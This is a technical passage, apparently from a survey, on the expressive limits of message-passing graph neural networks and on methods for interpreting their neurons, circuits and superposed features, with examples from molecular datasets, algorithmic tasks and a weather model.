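In words, the atom is a nitrogen with at least one carbon neighbour and at least two oxygen neighbours. If the graph includes hydrogen atoms, we could also rule out OH groups by requiring that each of these oxygens has no other neighbour.

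Barceló and colleagues showed how to turn any such formula into a network by giving each part its own coordinate. Below, $[z]$ means $z$ clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The first layer computes $a = [\text{number of oxygen neighbours} - 1]$ and $b = [\text{number of carbon neighbours}]$, and also keeps the nitrogen label $n$. Since the counts are whole numbers, $a$ and $b$ are either 0 or 1. The second layer computes $[n + a + b - 2]$, which is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. This coordinate is a sharp neuron in an ordinary message-passing network with sum aggregation.

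No graded modal formula expresses "lies on a triangle". In first-order logic, the property is

$$\exists y\, \exists z\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge E(y,z) \wedge E(z,x)\big)$$

The last condition refers back to the starting node $x$. Graded modal logic cannot express this, because each quantifier moves to a neighbour and a formula cannot refer back to an earlier node. No other formula in this logic can pick out the nodes that lie on a triangle either, since all nodes in the two triangles and the ring get the same vector, but only some of them lie on a triangle.

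Barceló and colleagues proved that a message-passing network can capture a first-order condition on nodes if and only if graded modal logic can express it. The "only if" part holds for every choice of aggregation. The theorem does not cover conditions outside first-order logic. For example, a network with sum aggregation can check whether a node has more nitrogen than oxygen neighbours, although no single first-order formula expresses this for nodes with arbitrarily many neighbours.

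A pattern with a formula can still be fuzzy. The fuzzy neuron from the film-actor network has a very short formula, "not at least eight neighbours".

### Rings and cliques

Plain message passing cannot, in general, recover rings or cliques of three or more nodes (groups in which every node is joined to every other). For example, it cannot distinguish decalin, which has two six-atom carbon rings that share a bond, from bicyclopentyl, which has two five-atom carbon rings joined by a bond. Each molecule has ten carbons, two of which are bonded to each other and have three carbon neighbours each. The other eight carbons also have the same kinds of neighbours in both molecules, so 1-WL assigns the same colours in the same numbers, with or without the hydrogens.

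Adding the size of each atom's smallest ring to its features distinguishes decalin, whose rings have six atoms, from bicyclopentyl, whose rings have five. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists more general remedies, including random features that make identical nodes different and networks that run separately on the subgraph around each node. Higher-order networks assign vectors to groups of $k$ nodes instead of single nodes. Chen and colleagues proved that the corresponding test, $k$-WL, can count all patterns of up to $k$ nodes. The computation required grows quickly with $k$, since a molecule of thirty atoms has 27,000 ordered triples.

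A network can sometimes label graphs correctly by their rings without being able to recognise a ring. One triangle and one six-node ring have different numbers of nodes, so a sum readout separates them, but each neuron still has the same activation on every node of both. In *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures*, Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt (2025) proved more generally that 1-WL may separate all the graphs in a set while leaving some of their nodes indistinguishable.

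The same caution applies to BA-2Motifs, where GIN classifies every graph correctly. The house has two nodes with three neighbours inside the motif, while every node of the five-node cycle has two. GIN may therefore be able to classify the graphs from neighbour counts alone, so its perfect accuracy does not prove that any neuron detects a cycle.

### Positions and counts

Geng and colleagues' claim that symmetric aggregation inherently loses where features are located relative to the molecule's skeleton is too strong in general. 1-propanol and 2-propanol both have a chain of three carbons and one oxygen, which is attached to an end carbon in 1-propanol and to the middle carbon in 2-propanol. The carbon bonded to the oxygen therefore has one carbon neighbour in 1-propanol and two in 2-propanol, so a single layer with sum aggregation separates them. Zopf (2022) notes in *1-WL Expressiveness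 Is (Almost) All You Need* that 1-WL separates any two trees that are not isomorphic. It therefore always distinguishes two different molecules without rings, even if they differ only in where their labels are placed.

The formal proposition is narrower and describes a real failure. Suppose a graph contains two triangles and a six-node ring. In one version, the triangle nodes are labelled N and the ring nodes C. In the other, the labels are swapped. In both versions, each of the six N nodes has two N neighbours and each of the six C nodes has two C neighbours. Position cannot be recovered here because 1-WL cannot distinguish the triangles from the ring even without labels. Adding a feature that marks the place, such as ring size, makes position recoverable. Where 1-WL can already distinguish the places, recovering position depends on what the network learns.

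Whether a network can count neighbours exactly depends on its aggregation function. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) matches each common aggregation function with a logic, for graphs of any fixed size. Networks that sum can express exactly the formulas of graded modal logic. The logic for networks that average uses the quantifier "at least a given fraction of the neighbours satisfy a formula", and the logic for networks that take the maximum uses "some neighbour satisfies a formula". In this setting, each logic is strictly weaker than the one before.

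Averaging networks are weaker still if one network has to work on graphs of every size. Under two assumptions that Schönherr and Lutz consider natural in practice (a continuous update and a final threshold), such a network cannot mix "some neighbour" with "all neighbours" in one formula, so it cannot check whether some neighbour has only oxygen neighbours. One oxygen among a million neighbours gives an average very close to zero, and a continuous function cannot map zero to 0 and every positive average, however small, to 1. This hardly matters in chemistry, because atoms have few neighbours. With at most four neighbours, the smallest share above zero is 1/4, so multiplying by four and clipping at 1 gives exactly 0 or 1.

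The loss of counts can matter, however. If a graph leaves out hydrogens and bond types, the sulfur in dimethyl sulfone has two carbon and two oxygen neighbours, while the sulfur in methanesulfenic acid has one of each. None of these neighbours has any other neighbour, so an averaging network gives both sulfurs the same vector at every depth. Adding the number of neighbours as a feature solves this problem for averaging, but not always for taking the maximum. An atom with one nitrogen and two oxygen neighbours has the same maximum and the same number of neighbours as an atom with two nitrogens and one oxygen.

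### Bonds and distance

Without hydrogens and bond types, ethanol and acetaldehyde are the same graph, C–C–O, so no network can tell them apart. Including hydrogens is enough in this case, because only ethanol's oxygen has a hydrogen neighbour. The more general remedy is to include the bond type in each message. Chen and colleagues extended the theoretical limit to networks that do this, with 2-WL as the corresponding test, so bond types do not remove the difficulty with rings.

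*LogiX-Me* (Palumbo, Ragno and colleagues) added bond types to a network built from graded modal logic. On MUTAG, the earlier network had found a rule for a carbon next to a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours. With bond types, the rule could also require a single bond between the carbon and the nitrogen and a double bond to an oxygen. This made the rules more precise but did not clearly improve the predictions. Average accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.3% on MUTAG and fell from 79.3% to 78.6% on Mutagenicity, and both changes are smaller than the variation between runs.

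A network of a given depth cannot recover patterns wider than its receptive field. Suppose a long carbon chain contains two nitrogens, far from either end. In a three-layer network, no atom's vector can depend on both nitrogens if they are seven or more bonds apart. The readout still reflects the presence of two nitrogens, but it is the same whether they are seven or eight bonds apart. A fourth layer distinguishes these distances, because an atom between nitrogens seven bonds apart can then receive information from both.

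Some properties cannot be detected no matter how many layers a network has. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a network that should output "true" at every node exactly when the graph has an isolated node. The other nodes receive no information about the isolated node because no path connects them to it. Barceló and colleagues therefore added a readout over the whole graph to every layer and proved that the resulting networks can express every formula of a larger logic, first-order logic with two variables and counting. Two nodes have the same 1-WL colour exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of that logic, so networks with global readouts still cannot recognise triangles.

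Higher-order methods also have limited reach. Chen and colleagues proved that $T$ rounds of $k$-WL cannot count induced paths with $(k+1)2^T$ or more nodes. For example, two rounds of 3-WL, which works on triples of nodes, cannot count induced paths with 16 or more nodes.

### How often real graphs tie

The usual objection to these examples is that real graphs are less symmetrical. Nodes with different elements or numbers of neighbours get different colours, and these differences spread to neighbouring nodes in the next round. Three studies measured the size of this effect. The table shows how many groups of graphs 1-WL forms on common datasets. If 1-WL separates all non-isomorphic graphs, there are as many groups as graphs.

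| Dataset | Non-isomorphic graphs | Groups after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 175 | 90 | 167 | 171 | Subramonian and colleagues |
| PROTEINS | 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,069 | Subramonian and colleagues |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 3,634 | 4,274 | 4,333 | Pellizzoni and colleagues |
| ZINC | 11,994 | 11,988 | 11,994 | 11,994 | Pellizzoni and colleagues |
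| ogbg-molpcba | 429,802 | 375,291 | 428,220 | 429,584 | Pellizzoni and colleagues |

Pellizzoni and colleagues used only atom types as labels, and on all seven of their molecular datasets 1-WL eventually separates every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. On Mutagenicity, four rounds are enough. So none of these datasets contains a pair like decalin and bicyclopentyl. Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* that the theorem about random graphs does not predict this, because benchmark graphs are not random.

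Zopf also removed the atom labels, which leaves only the pattern of connections to tell graphs apart. He calculated the best accuracy any classifier could reach if it had to give the same answer to all graphs in the same 1-WL group. After three rounds, this limit falls from 100% with atom labels to 96.8% without them on MUTAG, and from 99.8% to 99.4% on NCI1, another set of molecules. Differences in the number of neighbours are therefore mostly enough to separate the classes in these datasets.

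These limits assume a lookup table that already contains every graph in the dataset. On MUTAG, a table based only on the number of atoms of each element reaches 93.1%, even though it ignores bonds, and one based only on the total number of atoms reaches 86.2%. A high limit means that graphs with different labels rarely share an entry in the table, not that a network can learn the right distinction from examples. On PROTEINS, the limit after one round is 99.7%, but a one-layer GCN that Zopf trained could fit only 76.6% of the data. Part of that gap may come from GCN's aggregation, since GCN need not reach the 1-WL limit.

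For explanations, it matters more whether a node's colour determines the structure around it. Pellizzoni and colleagues measured how often the colour determines the node's ego-net, the subgraph of all nodes within a given distance of it and the edges among them. On Mutagenicity, the colour determines the radius-one ego-net for 88.0% of nodes after one round and 99.7% after three. On MCF-7, a set of compounds tested on cancer cells, the share rises from 38.9% to 99.6%. Across their datasets, two rounds more than the radius were enough for over 97% of nodes.

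The extra rounds help because they bring in context from further away. In a particular dataset, a carbon on a ring may always have surroundings that no chain carbon has, so its colour shows that it is on a ring. But the network is then relying on a regularity of the dataset. A carbon in a new molecule could have the same surroundings without being on a ring, and it would get the same colour.

This also affects how many training examples a network needs. Pellizzoni and colleagues showed that if a network recognises every graph as a whole, that number can grow with the number of possible graphs, which makes generalisation hopeless. If the colours determine the ego-nets, it depends instead on how many different local surroundings occur. Networks trained with only atom types as labels learned to count several patterns well. When they predicted the counts on unseen molecules, the area under the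 ROC curve ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Further experiments with rings and other cyclic patterns also gave good results, although the theory rules out counting such patterns exactly in arbitrary graphs.

Subramonian and colleagues compared the similarity of a trained GIN's vectors for pairs of graphs with the similarity of the graphs' 1-WL colours. On almost all the datasets, vector similarity better predicted whether two graphs had the same label than colour similarity did. Training had evidently moved the vectors of graphs that 1-WL distinguishes closer together. This makes sense for a classifier, because giving two mutagenic molecules similar vectors makes the final decision easier.

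Ties and blurred neurons are therefore different problems. On Mutagenicity, 1-WL leaves almost no ties after three rounds, so the theoretical limit cannot be the main reason if the neurons of a three-layer GIN respond to a broad mixture of neighbourhoods there. The nitro neuron above responds to only one pattern, even though its network cannot recognise a triangle. Adding ring sizes to the features or switching to a higher-order network would break the remaining ties, but each neuron could still combine the new information with the rest of its input.

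## What single neurons in trained graph networks have been found to detect

A message-passing network can contain both sharp and fuzzy neurons, so we have to examine trained networks to learn which kind training tends to produce. Xuanyuan and colleagues did this in 2022, in what they believed was the first neuron-by-neuron analysis of GNNs. For each neuron, they searched for a description, such as "next to two oxygens", and measured how well it matched the neuron's activations.

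### Matching a neuron to a description

The search follows a method that Mu and Andreas designed for image and language networks. It starts from a list of simple conditions chosen for the dataset. The list for MUTAG has fewer than thirty, including "is a carbon", "is next to a nitrogen" and "has exactly three neighbours". In each graph, a condition selects a set of nodes $C$, and a threshold on the neuron's activation selects another set $A$. The score for that graph is

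$$\frac{|C \cap A|}{|C \cup A|} \cdot \frac{\sum_{v \in C \cap A} h_v}{\sum_{v} h_v}$$

where $h_v$ is the neuron's activation on node $v$. The first factor, called intersection over union, divides the number of nodes in both sets by the number in at least one. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on the nodes in both sets.

Suppose a neuron has the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on four atoms and zero on the rest, and a description fits the first three atoms and two inactive ones. Six atoms either activate the neuron or fit the description, and three do both, so the first factor is 0.5. Those three atoms carry 2.7 of the total activation of 3.0, so the second factor is 0.9. The score is their product, 0.45.

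The method averages this score over all graphs and uses the threshold that gives the best average. To build longer formulas, it keeps the ten best candidates, joins each to another condition or its negation with "and" or "or", and again keeps the ten best results. The best formula's score is the neuron's interpretability score.

### Nitro groups, hubs and neighbour counts

The networks had two or three layers with 64 neurons each. On MUTAG, at least three neurons of a GIN acted more or less as nitro-group detectors, with slightly different formulas. Other neurons in the same network detected much broader patterns. One was active on any part of a molecule outside the carbon rings and nitro groups, and another on any atom other than fluorine or chlorine that had exactly one carbon neighbour.

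In graphs of Reddit threads, where nodes are users, one neuron detected a pattern typical of question-and-answer threads, in which a few users reply to many others. Another neuron was active on users more than one step away from a well-connected user.

The best matches came from the film-actor graphs (IMDB-Binary), where almost all active neurons depended on a node's number of neighbours. Many had a perfect score of 1, meaning that in every graph the neuron was active on exactly the nodes that fit the description.

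A short rule predicts these neurons without error, so in that sense they are not fuzzy. But Tzeng and Wu wanted neurons that identify a specific structure, and by that standard the perfect scores support their claim of fuzziness. The rule "at most seven neighbours" covers all 1,252 different immediate neighbourhoods that a node with one to seven neighbours can have, depending on which neighbours are joined to each other.

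The network may not have missed anything. The neuron that detects nodes with at most seven neighbours was strong evidence for action films, while a similar neuron with a limit of five was strong evidence for romance. If the genres differ mainly in the size of the groups that actors work in, there may be no critical subgraph to find.

Scores on MUTAG and Reddit were lower. Across ten networks per dataset, they roughly formed a bell curve, with more neurons near 0.5 than near either extreme. Xuanyuan and colleagues found descriptions at that level useful, though they are far from exact. For example, a neuron scores about 0.5 if both factors are 0.7, which means that 30% of its activation falls outside the nodes it shares with the description.

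### What a high score leaves open

People choose the candidate conditions, which limits what the search can find. For the film-actor graphs, the list contains only conditions on how many neighbours a node or its neighbours have, so every formula had to be about those numbers. The list for MUTAG has no condition about rings, so "carbon ring detector" is a human interpretation of a formula about nearby atoms. Plain message passing cannot recognise rings in general, and such a neuron may instead respond to carbons with two or three carbon neighbours, which in these molecules are mostly in rings.

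Low scores are ambiguous for the same reason. In networks with ten layers, the average score fell with depth, and Xuanyuan and colleagues suspected a link with over-smoothing, the blurring caused by repeated averaging. But their conditions only describe what lies within two steps of a node, while a neuron in the tenth layer can depend on nodes ten steps away. Some deep neurons may have scored badly because they detect patterns that the conditions couldn't describe.

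The search can also miss the best formula that can be built from its conditions. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best one. In image networks, they found that 10–40% of the explanations from earlier searches of this kind were suboptimal when concepts overlapped. The rate for graph networks may differ, but conditions such as "is a carbon" and "has three neighbours" often overlap in molecules.

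Intersection over union is a reasonable measure. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs. "Animal" gets a perfect score if a measure checks only that the description fits every image that activates the neuron, and "dog" gets one if it checks only that every image fitting the description activates the neuron. Intersection over union gives a perfect score only to "pet". It was one of five measures, out of eighteen, that passed the paper's two sanity checks, though the paper treats passing as necessary but not sufficient.

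Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a description on data that was not used to choose it. Xuanyuan and colleagues instead used the score from the search, which can make a long formula look better than it is.

Even a perfect match between a neuron and a description does not show that the neuron affects the decision. In these networks, the last layer's effect is easy to calculate, because the network adds up each neuron's activations over the graph and multiplies the total $n$ by one weight per class. Xuanyuan and colleagues measured importance by how much these products vary between classes. With two classes and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the variance is

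$$\frac{n^2 (w_1 - w_2)^2}{4}$$

so a neuron that raises both class scores equally has no importance. Some neurons for well-connected actors came close to this, with positive weights for both action and romance. On MUTAG and Reddit, the most important neurons typically had interpretability scores around 0.5, so the neurons that mattered most were not the ones with the best descriptions. Removing neurons was a poor test of importance because other neurons often carried the same information.

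Longer training generally lowered the scores. On MUTAG, networks trained for 100 and 400 passes through the data had the same test accuracy, but their neurons differed greatly in how easy they were to describe. On Reddit, the scores stayed high for about 50 passes, then dropped sharply with little gain in accuracy. High scores require very little training. This is unsurprising for neighbour counts, because a sum over identical neighbours grows with their number even when the weights are random, as long as they are positive.

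### Neurons that fire together

A neuron can also look unselective because the network uses it only in combination with others. The neurons $2n+m$ and $n+2m$ together identified a carbamate exactly, but neither did so alone. In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) therefore searched for sets of neurons that are active on the same node.

The INSIDE-GNN method builds an activation matrix for each layer, with a row for every node in the dataset and a column for every neuron. An entry is 1 if the activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. An activation rule pairs a set of neurons with a class. A graph supports the rule if the network assigns it to that class and at least one of its nodes activates every neuron in the set.

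A layer of twenty neurons has more than a million possible sets. To choose among them, INSIDE-GNN looks for combinations that would be surprising given how often each neuron is active and how many neurons are active on each node. From these totals it estimates $P(v,k)$, the probability that neuron $k$ is active on node $v$. The information content of a rule with neurons $S$ is then

$$\mathrm{IC} = \sum_{G} \max_{v} \Big( -\sum_{k \in S} \log_2 P(v,k) \Big)$$

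where the sum covers the graphs that support the rule and the maximum covers the nodes on which all its neurons are active.

In a small example, two graphs support a rule with two neurons, and the four probabilities are 0.72, 0.34, 0.99 and 0.47, which gives an information content of 3.13 bits. INSIDE-GNN divides this by a length penalty, here 2.2, and subtracts the corresponding value for graphs that the network puts in the other class. After selecting a rule, it sets the rule's probabilities to 1 so that it searches for something new next.

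Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues applied this to three-layer GCNs on six datasets and obtained 20 to 60 rules for each. They then gave a decision tree only the number of nodes matching each rule in each graph. The tree reproduced the network's decisions for 86% to 98% of test graphs, so the rules captured much of what the networks used.

A list of neurons still does not tell a chemist what the network detects. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues therefore looked for properties or subgraphs that distinguish nodes matching a rule from other nodes. They rated a description $D$ of a rule $R$ by its weighted relative accuracy,

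$$P(D)\,\big(P(R \mid D) - P(R)\big)$$

which is high if the description covers many nodes and most of them match the rule. A perfect description scores $P(R)(1 - P(R))$, which is at most 0.25.

One rule for the house class of BA-2Motifs combined six neurons. It applied to 474 graphs that the network classified as houses and 16 that it classified as cycles. The best description, which scored 0.240, was a node that has two neighbours and is not in a triangle, but has one neighbour that is. This describes a node on the floor of the house. But message passing cannot detect triangles in general, so the network must have relied on something that accompanies them in this dataset, most likely neighbour counts. Another rule for the same class had a description based mainly on neighbour counts that scored 0.224.

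For Mutagenicity, the search found recognisable fragments, including a nitrogen with two oxygens, a nitrogen with two hydrogens and a group of six carbons. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues showed only subgraphs with scores above 0.1, but a score above that threshold does not guarantee that a subgraph describes the rule well. If half of all examples match a rule, a subgraph that covers half of all examples scores 0.1 when only 70% of the examples it covers match. If only 12% of all examples match the rule, 0.1 is almost a perfect score.

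Several rules also shared the same subgraph as their best description. The neurons may be redundant, or the rules may describe the same fragment from different atoms. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also consider that subgraphs may be too crude to express the differences between rules. This would happen if the neurons detected fuzzy patterns.

They also deleted the atoms that matched a rule to see whether the prediction changed. On Mutagenicity, the predicted probability of the original class fell by 0.582 on average, compared with 0.177 when they deleted the parts GNNExplainer selected. But for each graph they used the rule whose deletion had the largest effect, which favours their method. When they kept only the selected parts, GNNExplainer did better, with a loss of 0.140 against 0.237 for the rules.

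### Building a graph to fit a rule

The descriptions above come from subgraphs that already occur in the data. *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) presents DISCERN, which instead builds a graph to fit each rule. It adds one edge at a time, runs the network on the result, and searches for a graph that strongly activates the rule's neurons. A realism score rewards bonds between atom types that commonly occur together.

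On Mutagenicity, the average distance between a generated graph's activations and the rule was 3.39, compared with 4.17 for the best subgraphs from the data and 4.13 for randomly generated graphs. The improvement is modest, and the distance is hard to interpret because a rule only requires its neurons to be above zero, while the distance is measured from 1 and so also increases when a neuron's activation exceeds 1.

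One of the generated graphs contained a hydrogen bonded to two carbons, which is chemically unrealistic. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that giving each carbon its own hydrogen produces a similar representation. This is expected because each carbon has one hydrogen neighbour in both graphs, which differ only further along the computation tree. A subgraph found for a rule can therefore be one of several that fit about equally well.

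### Circuits in networks that run algorithms

More recent work has examined how neurons combine to produce an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, defines a circuit as a part of a network's computation made up of components, such as neurons, and the connections that carry information between them. MINAR, by He and colleagues, finds such circuits in GNNs.

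Their main example is a two-layer network trained to compute the shortest distance from a source node to other nodes. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves this problem by repeatedly updating each node's estimated distance $d_v$:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u + w_{uv}\big)$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and a node counts as its own neighbour. The network also aggregates by taking the minimum, so it only has to learn the addition inside the brackets.

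MINAR runs the network on each graph and on a corrupted copy in which all edge lengths are zero and the source label is inverted. It estimates how much each connection between two neurons matters by multiplying the change in the first neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to the second. It then builds a circuit from complete input-to-output paths through the highest-scoring connections.

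The resulting circuit has 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, the minimum that theory predicts for this task. The circuit alone had a relative error of 0.0545 on test graphs with up to 200 nodes, slightly less than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the error to about 21,871. He and colleagues therefore tested whether the neurons drive the output, which comparing their activations with a description cannot show.

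The task made such a clean result much more likely, because the correct answer at each step is a single number and the aggregation matches the algorithm. Training also penalised the total size of the weights, which discourages the network from spreading a quantity over many neurons. The full network performed well after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the circuit still had 73 connections. It shrank to 31 after 2,000 passes and to 10 by 3,000. By the end, ranking connections by the size of their weights was enough to find the circuit. A network that classifies molecules, in contrast, has no known algorithm to copy, and many partial clues may lead it to the right label.

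The neurons in this circuit are not subgraph detectors either. A neuron that holds a distance of 5 has a precise meaning, but countless different graphs contain a node at that distance from the source.

In another version of the experiment, nodes did not count as their own neighbours, so the network had to compare a node's current distance $a$ with the best new one, $b$. It learned to compute the minimum as

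$$\min(a, b) = b - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$$

If $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 7, the correction is 3 and the result is $7 - 3 = 4$. The neuron that computes the correction is active whenever the new route is longer than the old one. This correctly describes when the neuron is active, but its purpose is clear only from the subtraction that follows.

MINAR also exposed a shortcut that test accuracy had hidden. He and colleagues trained a network to compute distances and also to decide whether a node can be reached from the source at all. It judged reachability correctly for 100% of test nodes, but it did so by calculating

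$$-0.2927\,d + 2.6463$$

where $d$ is its internal value for the distance. The result is negative when $d$ exceeds about 9, so the network would call a reachable node unreachable if it were far enough away.

Retraining the distance network from different starting weights produced circuits that did the same thing with different neurons. A label such as "neuron 50 detects nitro groups" may therefore not apply to another trained network with the same design.

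He and colleagues also studied a network that performs seven graph algorithms, with test accuracies from 36% to 98%. Using MINAR, they found circuits that accounted for much of the network's behaviour on most tasks and contained only a small fraction of its 99,712 connections. Tasks that depend on edge lengths shared many connections, as did tasks related to depth-first search. The researchers did not work out what individual neurons in this network computed, although they had done so for the distance network.

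### Single neurons in a weather model

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, tested neurons in a much larger network, GraphCast, a weather-forecasting GNN with 36.7 million parameters that passes messages over a mesh of 40,962 points on the globe. They took activations from the eighth of its sixteen layers and checked how well each neuron identified points inside tropical cyclones. The best neuron scored only 0.01 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. A feature that combines several neurons scored 0.48.

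Cyclones are so rare that a high score is hard to reach. There were about 10,000 other points for every cyclone point, so a neuron active on 90% of cyclone points and 2% of the others would score about 0.01. The low score therefore shows that no single neuron was selective enough to identify cyclones, though a neuron could still carry some information about them.

MacMillan and Ouellette also ran two checks that the early studies of neurons in GNNs lacked. They repeated their search for features on an untrained copy of GraphCast, where the features mostly marked particular regions of the globe instead of weather patterns. In the trained model, they strengthened or weakened the cyclone feature during a forecast, and the predicted storm became stronger or weaker accordingly.

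## How structural features come to share the same directions

In GraphCast, a combination of neurons identified cyclones far better than any single neuron. One possible reason is superposition, in which several features share the same directions in a hidden layer. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "contains a nitro group", that shifts the hidden vector in a particular direction.

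*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a minimal example with two features and one dimension. In a molecular version, $f_1$ is 1 if a molecule contains a nitro group and $f_2$ is 1 if it contains an amine, and each is 0 otherwise. A single neuron can store both as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The next layer then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ to recover the nitro group and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ to recover the amine. Both results are correct unless the molecule contains both groups, because $h$ is then 0, just as it is when the molecule contains neither.

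If each group occurs independently in a fraction $p$ of molecules, the error affects only $p^2$ of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the two ReLUs recover a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or 89% when $p = 0.1$. A linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are. Rare features can therefore share a direction with little loss of information if a non-linear step follows.

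Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements in small networks without message passing. They trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon.

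A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, rotated by 45 degrees so that one neuron responds to their sum and the other to their difference. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles. To identify superposition, we therefore have to measure the angles between feature directions, not just look at which features each neuron responds to.

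### Measuring the overlap

Pertl and colleagues found feature directions in two ways. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a yes-or-no property from a hidden vector $z$ by computing $w \cdot z + b$. They took $w$, scaled to length 1, as the property's direction. For whole classes they used centroids, averaging the graph vectors of all held-out graphs that belong to one class and no other:

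$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{|S_\ell|} \sum_{G \in S_\ell} h_G$$

The analysis excluded features that a network had not learned. The threshold for probes was low (an area under the ROC curve of 0.60), so some of the measured directions may be noisy.

The first measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent axes the directions use. It starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix that holds one direction per row, which show how far the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$,

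$$\mathrm{EffRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad \mathrm{SI} = \frac{k}{\mathrm{EffRank}}$$

where $k$ is the number of features. SI, the superposition index, is the number of features per effective axis.

The second measure, Welch-normalised overlap (WNO), concerns the angles. It compares the average squared cosine between pairs of directions with two reference values:

$$\mathrm{WNO} = 1 - \frac{1/r - \overline{\cos^2}}{1/r - \mu^2}, \qquad \mu^2 = \max\Big(0, \frac{k - r}{r(k-1)}\Big)$$

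Here $r$ is the effective rank rounded up, $1/r$ is the average for random directions, and $\mu^2$ is the Welch bound, a geometric lower limit on the average. A WNO of 0 means the least possible overlap, 1 means as much overlap as random directions have, and values above 1 mean more.

The neurons $2n + m$ and $n + 2m$, which together identified a carbamate, are an example. If their values are $a$ and $b$, then $2a - b = 3n$ and $2b - a = 3m$. The directions that read off nitrogen and oxygen are therefore (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and their cosine is −0.8. Their singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the effective rank is 1.75 and the SI is 1.14. The squared cosine is 0.64, the random average in two dimensions is 0.5 and the Welch bound is 0, so WNO is 1.28. The two features overlap more than random directions would on average, even though there is a dimension for each.

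The measures can also give conflicting results. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane have an SI of 1.5, because three features share two axes. But their WNO is 0, because no arrangement of three directions in a plane overlaps less.

### Widening the layer

Pertl and colleagues built the PAIRWISE dataset to study the effect of width while keeping the graph structure fixed. Every graph is a chain of 20 nodes. Each node has a 90% chance of getting one of 16 types at random and otherwise has no type. A chain belongs to class $k$ if two adjacent nodes both have type $k$, and it can belong to several classes. Each class covers only about 6% of chains, so the classes are rare enough to share directions with little downside.

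The networks had two layers. The first had 16 neurons, and the researchers varied the width $d$ of the second. They trained the networks with 16 random seeds. They measured the class centroids in the graph vectors and trained probes on the node vectors to detect whether a node has a given type and whether it is next to a node of that type.

As the layer widened, overlap first fell, then rose around $d = 16$, where the width matches the number of classes, and then fell again. GCN, GIN and GAT all followed this pattern, though GAT's peaks were usually smaller and GCN's curves smoother.

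Pertl and colleagues attribute the pattern to two effects of extra width, which can spread existing features further apart or make room for new ones. They propose that spreading dominates at first, new features take up the extra room around $d = 16$, and spreading dominates again once the network has learned all the features it can use. Their results fit this explanation, since the peak usually came where the number of learned features levelled off and the test loss flattened. The explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the two effects separately.

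In the widest layers, the class centroids came close to the ideal arrangement, but the node properties often overlapped at least as much as random directions. The readout had evidently separated classes that the node vectors still mixed. Training does not push the node properties into separate directions as long as the readout can use them as they are.

### Cycles that share a direction

The second dataset, CONJUNCTION, has no node types, only structure. Its graphs contain cycles of three to six nodes, and each node's only input feature is its degree, or number of neighbours. A graph gets label A if it contains both a triangle and a hexagon, and label B if it contains both a square and a pentagon. Pertl and colleagues trained three-layer networks with 16 neurons per layer, using 250 seeds per architecture. They then trained four probes on the node vectors, one for each cycle length, to predict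 whether a node lies on a cycle of that length. Four more probes on the graph vectors predicted whether the graph contains a cycle of each length.

The table shows how often at least one pair of the four directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9, meaning that the lines they lie on were less than 26 degrees apart.

| Architecture | Nodes, mean pooling | Nodes, maximum pooling | Graphs, mean pooling | Graphs, maximum pooling |
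|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

In 15.1% of the GCN runs with mean pooling, all four node-level directions were nearly parallel. The pairs that most often shared a direction were triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. Some networks with heavy overlap still classified every test graph correctly.

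The graph vectors followed the labels more closely. In GIN with mean pooling, the triangle direction aligned with the hexagon direction, which matches label A. But triangles and hexagons occur together in half of the graphs, compared with 39% if they were independent, so a probe for one may partly detect the other. This co-occurrence cannot explain why the square and pentagon directions pointed opposite ways, since squares and pentagons occur together just as often. Pertl and colleagues suggest that the opposition helps the network reject graphs with only one of the two.

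### Why nearby lengths overlap

To explain the node-level pairs, Pertl and colleagues approximate a network's node vectors as a weighted sum of the terms $\tilde{A}^k X$. The diagonal entries of $\tilde{A}^k$ describe closed walks, which return to their starting node after $k$ steps. Pertl and colleagues argue that detectors for different cycles have to reuse many of the same short closed walks, which pushes the directions for cycles of similar length together.

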